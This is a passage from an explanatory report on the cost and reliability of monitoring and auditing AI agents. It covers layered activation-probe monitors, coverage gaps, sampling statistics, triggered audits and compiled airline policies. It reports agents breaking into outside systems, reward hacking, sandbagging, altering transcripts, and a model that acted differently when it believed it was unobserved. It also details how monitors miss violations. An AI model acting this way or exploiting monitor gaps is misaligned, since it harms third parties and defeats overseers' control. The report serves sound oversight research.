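PolicyGuard's verifier for the simulated airline agent had a similar overhead, about 21%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because that verifier checked one written policy, while OpenAI's system monitors long research runs for attacks and sabotage.

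OpenAI tightened its architectural constraints in the same weeks, which was also expensive. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. The company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly to harden the environments and extend the monitoring. In mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the stricter sandboxes. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

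It is therefore impossible to tell which kind of control cost OpenAI more in 2026. However, moving a workload to a stricter sandbox is mostly one-time work, apart from retesting, while the 20% cost recurs on every run.

### October: four automated layers and a human response

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, divides the system into layers:

1. Layer 0 consists of activation probes.
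2. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
3. Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
4. Layer 3 is an automated investigation.
5. The human response comes last.

An activation probe reads numbers inside the model instead of the text that the model writes. To produce each token, a language model passes the text so far through many layers of computation, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

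score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d

Here a₁ to a_d are the activations at one layer and w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises a flag.

The probe's weights come from examples. The interpretability company Goodfire describes one method in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Researchers collect the model's activations on two sets of simple examples, one with the behaviour they want to detect and one without it, then average each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far the model's current activations point in that direction.

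This takes very little computing. If a layer has 10,000 activations, the probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 100 billion, ten million times as many. OpenAI can therefore run its activation classifiers at every token the model produces.

A flag from a probe indicates that something may be wrong but gives little idea what the agent did, so the later layers have to find out. In August OpenAI described these layers as increasingly sophisticated and computing-intensive investigators that examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. A reviewer model can judge the run it is shown, while an investigative agent can also search for more evidence, which takes longer and costs more.

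Under the August rules, the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent might therefore continue for an hour after the activity surfaces. A false alarm that staff cannot clear in time also interrupts legitimate work, and the cost model included such losses (L) only for architectural constraints.

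The layers save money because few runs reach the expensive ones. The example below uses invented prices and numbers for a million runs.

| Stage | Runs that reach it | Price per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Model-based reviewer | 20,000 | $0.60 | $12,000 |
| Investigative agent | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Automated investigation | 100 | $100 | $10,000 |
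| Human response | 20 | $500 | $10,000 |

The total is $43,000, or 4.3 cents per run. Sending all million runs to the reviewer would cost $600,000, not counting the cost of investigating flags. Most of the saving comes from the probes sending only 2% of runs to the reviewer. If they sent 10% and the later proportions stayed the same, the total would rise to $211,000.

On a run that costs $3, an overhead of 4.3 cents is about 1.4%. OpenAI's August estimate for its multistage system was 20%, so its classifiers must escalate far more than 2% of runs, or its monitors must cost much more than the invented prices used here.

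This design's weakness is that misses accumulate. If each of the four automated layers catches 90% of the violations that reach it, and their errors are independent, the system catches only about 66% (0.9⁴). The probes matter most, because no later layer checks a run that they fail to flag.

One remedy is to also send the reviewer a random sample of unflagged runs. In the example above, sending 2% of them would add about $11,800 to the cost and give an estimate, subject to sampling error, of what the probes miss. OpenAI evaluates its own system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which people play the attacker.

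### What each monitor looks for

Overhead figures are comparable only between monitors that do the same job, and most of these monitors do different jobs. Goodfire's probe looks for reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a task without doing what it was meant to require, for example by copying an answer key. Other companies use probes to catch people who misuse their models. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 guarded against users who wanted help with dangerous weapons. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* compares a later Anthropic system with one from Google DeepMind. Both start with probes that take little compute and send suspicious cases to a language model.

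| Monitor | What it looks for | What it reads first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal system | Unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour, attempts to defeat safeguards | The agent's activations at every token |
| Goodfire's probe | Reward hacking | The model's activations |
| Anthropic's later system | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Activations at all layers, for both the request and the answer |
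| Google DeepMind's system | Help with cyberattacks | Activations at one middle layer, for the request only |
| PolicyGuard | Breaches of an airline's service policy | The agent's proposed actions |

None of the first four would detect that an airline's agent had given a refund to a passenger who wasn't entitled to one. An agent may have to follow hundreds of instructions. To check them all with probes, a company would need examples for each one, and probably new weights whenever it changed models, because a direction found in one model's activations generally means nothing in another's. The multiplications would still cost almost nothing, but the examples, labels and tests would add noticeably to S, the cost of writing the rule in a form that someone can check.

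Probes may also depend on whether the model represents its behaviour as a violation. According to Goodfire's own results, its probe responds to an internal signal associated with cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection, and catches cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. A model that cheats on a test may well represent its behaviour as cheating, but an agent that misreads the refund policy represents its behaviour as following the rules, so it may not produce that signal.

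Violations must also be rare for a layered system to be cheap. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-source models and three benchmarks. At those rates, even a perfect probe would have to pass at least half of all runs to the later layers, so layering would save little. The company would have to either accept the probe's verdict as final or repair the tests that reward cheating.

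Probes also need access to the model's internal computations, which OpenAI has for its own models. An online shop that rents a closed model and the shop's outside auditor normally see only text, so they have to use the more expensive methods.

### Auditing coverage

Even an excellent monitor cannot catch anything in a run it never receives. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face break-in, in which the company states that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day beforehand. That monitoring was not running on those agents. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, about a system it has since improved, but if it is right, the gap was in the monitor's coverage, not in its ability to recognise an attack.

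The 99.9% figure from March is consistent with this, because it was a share of internal coding-agent traffic and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest workloads and had not monitored every training and inference run that used tools. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman also found that coverage of the company's agent activity was incomplete as of 21 July. A coverage figure is therefore of little use to an auditor who doesn't know which runs it includes.

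To check coverage, an auditor needs a list of every run that took place and a list of every run the monitor received. The first list should come from a source independent of the monitor, such as the software that assigns work to machines. Any run missing from the second list is a gap. A script can compare the lists without reading what the agents wrote, so this part of behavioural monitoring is about as easy to check as a network limit.

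The hard part is making sure the first list is complete. Anthropic's search for break-ins missed a whole set of transcripts, and an agent started on a local machine may not appear in any central record. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page lists as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". An auditor could use such a record if it included every workload.

The scope of the requirement also needs checking. A run's configuration shows whether it involves tools, but deciding whether a model has "Sol capability or higher" takes tests and someone's interpretation of the results. If staff place a new model just below that threshold, the monitor may report full coverage of the required runs while that model works unobserved.

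A company could reduce this work by making coverage an architectural constraint. The service that runs its models could block all output unless the monitor was connected. The auditor would then test the block after each change to the service instead of comparing lists of runs, although agents that ran outside the service would still go undetected. The constraint would not change how reliable the monitor's verdicts are.

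Gaps can be hard to repair afterwards. A company that has kept its transcripts can have them read months later, as Anthropic did. But systems don't normally keep activations, and recovering them means running the same model again. Henry reports that METR could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI told METR its own researchers could not either. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because METR found that the agents had made small alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

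Outsiders have begun to check some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four organisations, including METR and Goodfire, would evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems on site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The extent of access is crucial for checking coverage, because an assessor who can see only the runs the monitor covered cannot find the ones it missed.

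### Will cheaper monitoring close the gap?

As AI gets cheaper, the cost of monitoring may matter less. If reading a run soon costs a hundredth of a cent, having to read every run will hardly matter. The cost model partly supports this, since cheap reviews pushed the break-even point past a million runs. For a small company with a few thousand runs a year, monitoring may already be cheap enough that price should not be the deciding factor.

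However, r is only the price of reading, and someone also has to review the flags. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models as auditors on agent transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding one's true abilities). At $5 of staff time per flag, false alarms at that rate cost about $0.25 per run, even if the reading is free. With the $20,000 limit from the earlier example, the break-even point is 80,000 runs.

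OpenAI's alerts in March were far rarer. At one alert per 20,000 runs and $100 per alert, the cost is half a cent per run, and the break-even point is 4 million runs. OpenAI's coding agents passed that number in less than five months. But a company of its size would spend much more than $20,000 on its limits, so falling prices could well make monitoring cheaper for some of its workloads. The remaining objection for those workloads would be the unknown miss rate.

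Cheaper computing also may not reduce monitoring's percentage overhead. If the agents and their monitors run on similar models and both become cheaper at the same rate, monitoring still costs 20% as much as the inference it covers. Companies may respond to lower prices by running more agents for longer, which could raise the total bill.

*GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company needs a stronger monitor for each new generation of agents, the price of a review of the same quality may fall slowly or even rise. The strongest models may also refuse to act as monitors. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts in Hall and Thompson's test. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but kept the original so that their results would be comparable with earlier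 ones.

Serious investigations remain expensive. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI services to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, according to Hall and Thompson. That is about $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts, although the money also paid for work on a message board that had left 1.2 million file fragments. METR warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable and might have made undetected errors. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, much as Anthropic's offline monitor had accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation.

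Cheaper AI will also make architectural constraints easier to check. OpenAI is investing in automation that uses its own models to continuously attack the boundaries of its research environments, which should lower k, the cost of checking one change.

For some purposes, an auditor does not need to read every run. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of it.

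## Auditing a sample of agent runs

An auditor who wants to know how common violations are, but doesn't need to catch every one, can review a sample of runs and estimate the rate among the rest. In the cost model, q is the share of runs the auditor reviews. If the sample is random, the auditor can work out in a short calculation how much certainty is lost by not reviewing every run.

### What a clean sample shows

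Suppose that a share v of all runs contain a violation and that the auditor draws n runs at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − v of being clean, so the whole sample is clean with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. The auditor then works out how high v could be before a clean sample became a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − v)

If n sampled runs show no violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true violation rate, v, is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05, because ln(1 − v) is close to −v when v is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients had liver failure, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 1 in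 1,000.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $0.60 per review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | $35 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $179 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $1,797 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $17,974 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About $1.8 million |

Auditors need very few reviews to detect a common failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether AI companies still understand the research their AI systems help produce. If a quarter of such audits would end in failure, running 17 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure.

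The formula for the sample size does not include the total number of runs. An online shop with 300,000 runs a year and an AI company with 300 million both need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000. A firm with only 5,000 runs can't draw that many, but it can review all of them for $3,000. In the earlier break-even table, reviewing one run in ten cost $0.06 for every run the agent made, so the total cost rose with the number of runs. A fixed sample of 30,000 runs costs about $18,000 regardless of how many runs the agent makes.

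This weakens the claim that architectural constraints are cheaper to check at scale. The cost of sampling depends mainly on how often the system changes, because a sample describes only the runs it came from. If the shop installs a new model or rewrites the agent's instructions, the auditor needs a new sample. The cost of the architectural audit also grows with the number of changes, although the earlier example assumed that each one costs $200 to check.

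The two audits still don't provide the same assurance. A violation rate just under 1 in 10,000 means up to 30 violations a year at the shop and up to 30,000 at the AI company. That rate may be acceptable for a rule about polite emails, but hardly for a rule against breaking into other companies' computers.

The upper bound of 3/n applies only if the sample contains no violations. If one of the 29,956 runs contains a violation, the bound rises to about 4.74/n, or 1 in 6,300. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, so 30,000 runs of the same ten tasks provide little evidence about how an agent behaves on other tasks.

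### Where the price of $0.60 comes from

The $0.60 is an average from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They built an AI auditor that checks benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, for faults such as wrong official answers. To estimate the cost, they sampled ten audits from each of six benchmarks. The average cost per audit ranged from $0.40 to $0.80 across the benchmarks.

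Those audits examined task definitions and grading code rather than recorded runs, so reviewing an agent's run may cost more or less. In the trace-auditing experiment described earlier, checking every action took about 47,800 tokens per run. At the prices Wang and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 4.7, that would cost about 18 cents.

Long runs cost much more to audit. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that some test runs need between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. At $5 per million tokens, reading 100 million tokens once would cost $500, and reading a sample of 29,956 runs of that length would cost about $15 million.

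### Reviewers who miss violations

The rule of three holds only if the reviewer recognises every violation in the sample. If violations occur at rate v and the reviewer misses a fraction m of them, a sampled run reveals a violation with probability v(1 − m), and the auditor needs about 3 / (v(1 − m)) runs. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a rate of 1 in 20 takes 59 transcripts with a perfect reviewer and 119 with one that misses half the violations. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, a miss rate of 10% raises the required sample from 29,956 to about 33,300.

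An auditor can tolerate a known miss rate, but measuring that rate is harder because a useful estimate takes about 100 confirmed violations. If one run in ten contains a violation, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. If one in 10,000 does, they have to read about a million, and sampling is meant to avoid that much reading.

Mohl and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested AI scanners that search transcripts for flaws in benchmarks. They picked many transcripts that the scanners had flagged, but still struggled to reach 100 confirmed cases. They also planted flaws in some tasks to help develop the scanners. When they gave models access to the answers, the transcripts rarely showed this clearly, because the models often solved the tasks without using them. When they told the models to reveal that access, the scanners almost always detected it, but these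 cases were much less realistic.

A miss rate can also vary by type of violation. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering agent in Singapore. An AI judge reviewed the agent's conversations and was better at noticing faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that depended on several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer had never ordered. An average miss rate would mislead an auditor who cared mostly about orders.

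In one batch of 100 conversations, the system's automatic pass-or-fail check failed none, while people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Applying the rule of three to the zero failures would have put the defect rate below 3%. The judge's notes recorded suspected bugs in 125 of a larger set of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected its scores to the pass-or-fail check, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions. Before relying on a clean result, an auditor should check that the reviewer is able to report a defect.

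### Reviewers who raise false alarms

Suppose 100 of a million runs contain a violation. A reviewer who reads every run, catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant runs will flag 90 runs with violations and 9,999 without. Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, even though the reviewer judges about 99% of all runs correctly.

Someone has to sort through those flags. At $0.60 per review and $5 per flag, the audit costs about $650,000, or $7,200 for each violation it catches. It is worthwhile only if catching a violation prevents more than $7,200 of harm, or if knowing about the violation has some other value.

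The flags also give a false picture of how common violations are. The reviewer flags 1.0089% of runs, about a hundred times the true rate of 0.01%. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges. In the terms of the cost model, f is the share of reviewed runs that the review flags. If a is the false alarm rate, then

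f = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)a

because flags come either from violations that the reviewer catches or from compliant runs that the reviewer misjudges. Solving for v gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

v = (f − a) / (1 − m − a)

In the example, this is (0.010089 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.01) = 0.0001, the true rate.

The correction works well when violations are common, but here it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the false alarm rate is really 1%. If the auditor believes it is 0.9%, the estimate rises to 0.12%, twelve times the true violation rate. If the auditor believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. Measuring the false alarm rate even to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 compliant runs that people had already labelled.

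*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak reviewer also makes the estimate unstable, because it shrinks the correction's denominator. One of the scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested caught 17% of broken-tool problems and wrongly flagged 8% of sound transcripts. That gives a denominator of 0.09, which multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Their best scanner, which looked for tasks that a model could pass by guessing, caught 93% and wrongly flagged 14%, for a denominator of 0.79. The correction cannot be applied to the ordering agent's pass-or-fail check, because that check flagged nothing.

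When violations are rare, having people check every flag is usually better. If they reject all the false ones, a is zero and the estimate is the confirmed rate divided by 1 − m. In the example, 90 confirmed violations divided by 0.9 gives 100. Checking the 10,089 flags costs $50,000 at the earlier price, and the auditor also learns which runs went wrong. Mohl and colleagues assume such checks in calculating their sample sizes. They note that without the checks, the false alarm rate limits how low a violation rate an audit can rule out.

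### Seven runs among 481 million

Estimating a rate is different from finding a particular violation. The agents that broke into outside systems through Anthropic's accidentally open test environments did so in seven runs, and the company's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. Treat each of the seven runs as one transcript. If an auditor samples a share q of all transcripts, each incident run escapes with probability 1 − q, so the auditor finds at least one with probability

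1 − (1 − q)⁷

A 5% sample would contain 24 million transcripts and cost $14 million at $0.60 each, but it would have only about a 30% chance of including an incident run. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to sample about 35% of all transcripts.

Two smaller collections could have replaced the full set: the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first-stage filter flagged for signs of internet access, and the 141,006 runs from July's review, which contained six of the incident runs.

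| Collection | Incident runs | Sample needed for 95% | Transcripts to review | Cost at $0.60 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything searched | 7 | 35% | 167 million | $100 million |
| Transcripts the filter flagged (if it flagged all seven) | 7 | 35% | 3.2 million | $1.9 million |
| Runs thought to have had internet access | 6 | 39% | 55,000 | $33,000 |

An auditor who knows how the test environments were configured can make the audit about 3,000 times smaller, because they only need to look for break-ins in the runs that could have reached the internet. Knowing about the architecture can therefore make a behavioural audit much less work, even where the architecture itself has failed.

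All of this depends on having a complete list of exposed runs, and Anthropic's July list was missing the seventh run. An auditor who read every run on that list would not have found that break-in. A random sample of all 481 million runs could have included it, but would have taken far more work to check.

The 95% is also the probability of finding at least one incident run, not all of them. The seven runs make up four incidents, one with four runs that attacked the same company and three with a single run each. A 35% sample has only about a 3.5% chance of including a run from all four. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 98% of the transcripts. One discovery can be enough, however, because it prompts a full search, as it did at Anthropic.

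If reviewers miss 10% of break-ins, the auditor needs to sample 39% of the full set instead of 35%. A reviewer who recognised only one break-in in three would not quite reach 95% even by reading everything. Missed break-ins are a realistic worry, since one of Anthropic's own monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in.

### Choosing runs that look suspicious

If violations are rare, an auditor can find more of them by concentrating on runs that are more likely to contain one than by sampling at random. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling rare but important categories at a higher rate. It also suggests looking at runs with tool errors, and at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

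A sample chosen this way overstates how common violations are, but the auditor can correct for this if every run had a known chance of selection. Suppose the auditor reviews one in ten suspicious runs and one in a thousand ordinary ones. Each violation found among the suspicious runs then counts as ten, and each one found among the ordinary runs counts as a thousand, so a single violation among the ordinary runs can change the estimate a great deal. Mohl and colleagues used this kind of weighting for their own results.

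The auditor still has to review some runs that look fine. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to review as few AI decisions as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape below a chosen target. The auditor sees a confidence score for each decision but learns whether the decision was wrong only by auditing it. An auditor who never checks confident decisions therefore can't find out when that confidence is misplaced.

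*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the October 2026 experiment mentioned in the cost model, tested a triggered audit, which selects individual actions within a run. Before the agent acts, the system applies simple rules to the proposed action and what came before it. A rule can fire on a single action or on a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule fires, an AI auditor reads the recent history and decides whether to block the action.

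The researchers did not write the final rules by hand. They began with one rule that sent every action capable of changing something or sending information out to the auditor. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model that also served as the auditor, then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, after seeing examples of missed violations and false alarms. The researchers kept a revision only if it improved this score:

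detection rate − false alarm rate − 0.1 × (token use / original token use)

The main test replayed recorded runs of four older models on simulated office tasks. It used only runs that two separate methods had both classified as safe or both classified as unsafe, with 154 for development and 149 for the test. Before tuning, the triggered audit caught 37.0% of the unsafe test runs. Tuning raised this to 72.8%, compared with 81.5% when the auditor checked every action. AI audits per run fell from 8.15 to 2.33.

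The researchers also built two small systems of several agents. In one, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to get a database destroyed. Each system had ten attack runs and ten harmless ones. Triggered and full auditing both detected every attack and raised no false alarms, but triggered auditing used 82% fewer tokens in the first system and 86% fewer in the second. Most of the reduction came from harmless runs, where the rules almost never fired. Real deployments consist mostly of harmless runs, so the reduction there might be even larger.

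These tests were very small. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an audit that catches ten attacks out of ten could still miss up to 26% of attacks, and one that raises no false alarms in ten harmless runs could still wrongly flag up to 26% of them. In the main test, the tuned audit caught 59 of 81 unsafe runs, so its true detection rate on similar runs could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 81%. It wrongly flagged four of 68 safe runs, so its false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%. Over a million safe runs, that would mean between about 20,000 and 140,000 interruptions.

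Some of the detections were also accidental. The auditing model's provider had safeguards that sometimes blocked a transcript, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. Fourteen of the 59 detections came only from these refusals, and without them the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. On a separate set of validation runs, the tuned audit wrongly flagged 24.2% of the safe runs, about four times the rate in the main test. The audit probably does save tokens, but auditors can't yet tell how many more violations it misses as a result. Random reviews of the actions that no rule selected, like the random checks suggested for OpenAI's layered monitor, would help to measure that.

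### Pricing misses and false alarms: a study of tax records

The cost model omits the harm done by violations that an audit misses. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, November 2026) put a price on that harm in a different field. It tested automated auditors on the tax records of invented Brazilian companies, where they looked for errors in invoices, accounts and scanned receipts. Its results don't apply directly to checking AI agents, but its method would carry over.

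The study scores an auditor by the cost of the errors it misses and of its false findings. For errors that take judgement to spot, such as personal spending booked as a business expense, a miss costs the amount at stake plus a 75% fine, multiplied by the probability that the tax authority would catch it. A false finding costs R$250 of professional time. If R$40,000 is at stake and the probability is 15%, a miss costs 0.15 × 1.75 × R$40,000 = R$10,500, the same as 42 false findings. If the probability is 5%, a miss costs the same as 14 false findings. Which auditor is best therefore depends partly on how strictly the state enforces the law.

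Theodoro and Theodoro compared fixed rules, which an ordinary program applies, with AI agents that could search the records and read the documents. These are the average losses per company for the strongest set of rules and the best AI agent, over 30 companies:

| Quality of the scanned documents | Fixed rules | Best AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | R$108 | R$5,699 |
| Slightly degraded | R$1,858 | R$6,447 |
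| Badly degraded | R$4,937 | R$5,986 |

The rules clearly outperformed the AI agent on clean and slightly degraded scans, but on badly degraded ones the difference was too small to be sure of. The comparison favours the rules, because the researchers added four of them after the first results. The same agent had easily beaten the original set, which lost R$15,719 per company. Much of the rules' advantage therefore came from someone working out what to look for and writing it down, which is the cost Kaplow associates with rules as opposed to standards.

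Adding an AI agent to the strong rules did not clearly help. In a later round with 60 companies, the agent flagged nine more real errors and 123 false ones. The combination cost slightly less on average, though the difference could be chance, and it cost more for most companies. Using the AI model only to transcribe the scanned pages, then checking them with the rules alone, beat that combination for 54 companies and never did worse.

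When the researchers changed the format of a delivery date, the rules also missed all 15 of the affected errors, while the AI agent found them all. A new rule would fix that, but someone would have to notice the problem first. Theodoro and Theodoro call their results exploratory, and one of their quality checks failed in the later round.

For agents, the study supports using a script to check whatever a script can, such as whether a refund exceeded $100, and paying for AI review only where the words need interpreting. It also offers a way to choose how many runs to audit. An auditor can add the expected harm of missed violations to the behavioural side of the cost model and keep reviewing runs until the next review costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent. That harm is hard to estimate for agents, because nobody has published figures for their mistakes comparable to the cost Brazilian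 law sets for a tax error.

### Why random audits deter firms but not models

Random inspection can deter violations as well as measure them, because people change their conduct when they might be caught. Suppose a company would gain $1 million by breaking a rule and there is a 5% chance that an audit would expose it. The company expects to lose by breaking the rule if the fine exceeds $20 million, since 5% of $20 million is $1 million. The inspector can influence every company by auditing only 5% of them, provided that none can predict whether it will be chosen.

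Auditing a sample can deter a company because the company knows about the audits, would have to pay a fine for violations and can decide to behave differently. An AI model pays no fine and keeps no profit. A run usually ends long before anyone reviews it, and the model that starts the next run normally has no memory of what happened. If an auditor reviews 5% of runs and the agents behave as they otherwise would, the audit catches at most 5% of violations and prevents none of the rest.

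Telling the model that someone may review its work might have some effect, but Anthropic's investigation gives reasons for doubt. When the researchers altered Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked. It also admitted possible harm more readily when it had read that no outside observer would see its answers. Being watched may therefore change a model's actions less than its writing, which auditors rely on.

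Training is the closest thing to a penalty. A developer can use violations found in an audit to train the next version of the model, and Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the kind of biased reasoning seen in the break-ins. But training changes the model's dispositions directly and does not rely on the model fearing an inspection. It also shares a risk with fines on companies: if training rewards runs that the reviewer does not flag, it rewards missed violations along with good behaviour.

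Random audits can still deter the company that operates the agents, because it can be fined and it can choose a different model, give clearer instructions or restrict what the agents can reach. The threat of a fine would have given Anthropic and its partner a stronger reason to check, though it would not have cleared up their misunderstanding. Testing the connection before each run may be the cheapest way for a company in that position to reduce its expected fines.

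## An airline's service policy in prose and in code

A typical customer-service policy contains some requirements that a script can check and others that need judgement. An airline might tell its agent to cancel a ticket only within 24 hours of booking, and to be considerate. The airline can turn the time limit into an architectural constraint with a compiled policy, which is a written policy translated into code that allows or refuses each action. Auditors no longer need to search transcripts for late cancellations, but someone has to check that the code matches the written policy.

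### The τ-bench airline test

Researchers often test compiled policies on τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark of simulated customer service. A language model plays the customer. The agent has the company's policy in its instructions and uses tools to read and change the company's database. The airline part has 50 tasks and 14 tools, six of which can change the database, for example by booking or cancelling a flight. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes each task in the current version, τ²-bench, as requiring the agent either to refuse a forbidden request or to carry out a permitted one correctly. *PolicyGuard* counts 24 airline tasks that require a refusal and 26 that require carrying out a permitted request.

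The airline score depends on the final state of the database and on whether the agent told the customer certain facts, not on whether the agent followed every rule along the way. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, examined 1,368 runs from the benchmark's retail part. They found 32 cases, across 17 runs, in which an agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Of those 17 runs, 13 received full marks.

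Some of the answer keys were wrong too, because the people who wrote the test sometimes misapplied the policy. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling.

Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* excludes the faulty tasks. The most accurate agent listed completes 83.1% of its runs correctly and scores 0.98 out of 1 for compliance. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, now an older model, scores 67.7% and 0.92. Agents are also inconsistent. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests on τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63% of airline runs but succeeded on all four attempts for only 34% of the tasks.

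Newer models still struggle with harder policies. In *LLM agents do not reliably follow company policies*, Lex summarises a 2026 benchmark with 65 tasks. In one task, a vice-president tells the agent by email to dismiss an employee immediately, although company policy reserves that decision for two other officials. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials.

### One cancellation clause, from prose to code

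*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of the airline's cancellation clause that lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy and basic economy passengers need travel insurance. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling.

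The rules that Palumbo and colleagues compiled add that insurance counts only if the reason for cancelling is health or weather, that business-class passengers can always cancel, and that nobody can cancel once part of the trip has been flown. To apply all these rules, a program needs the following facts.

| Fact | Where the program can find it |
|---|---|
| Cabin, insurance and time of booking | The reservation record |
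| Whether the airline cancelled the flight, or it has already left | The flight records |
| The customer's reason for cancelling | Only the customer's messages |
| Whether the customer confirmed | Only the customer's messages |

The clause governs one tool call, `cancel_reservation`. For a reservation r, the condition is roughly this:

```
allow cancel_reservation(r) only if
    the agent has looked up r
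    and no flight in r has departed
    and the customer has confirmed
    and ( cabin(r) = business
          or r was booked less than 24 hours ago
          or the airline cancelled a flight in r
          or ( r is insured and the reason is health or weather ) )
```

If the condition fails, the harness rejects the call and returns the reason, which the agent can explain to the customer. In one benchmark task, the customer claims to have booked that morning, but the record shows that the booking is 13 days old. In another, the customer lies about having insurance. Neither lie can satisfy the condition, because the program reads the booking time and insurance status from the reservation record.

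The program has no such record of a customer's health. If an insured customer writes that they are ill, the program can establish only that they gave illness as the reason. The word "health" is also ambiguous, since it might not cover a passenger whose child is ill. A human agent would decide when the case came up, but a programmer has to decide beforehand or let a language model interpret the message.

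Customer confirmation is harder to encode than it looks. Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules accept any earlier confirmation in the conversation, whichever reservation it was for. A customer who said yes to changing one booking could meet the confirmation requirement for cancelling another. Their retail rules are stricter and accept an earlier confirmation only if it was for the same order and the agent's proposal matches the action it is about to take.

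### Guards generated from the policy document

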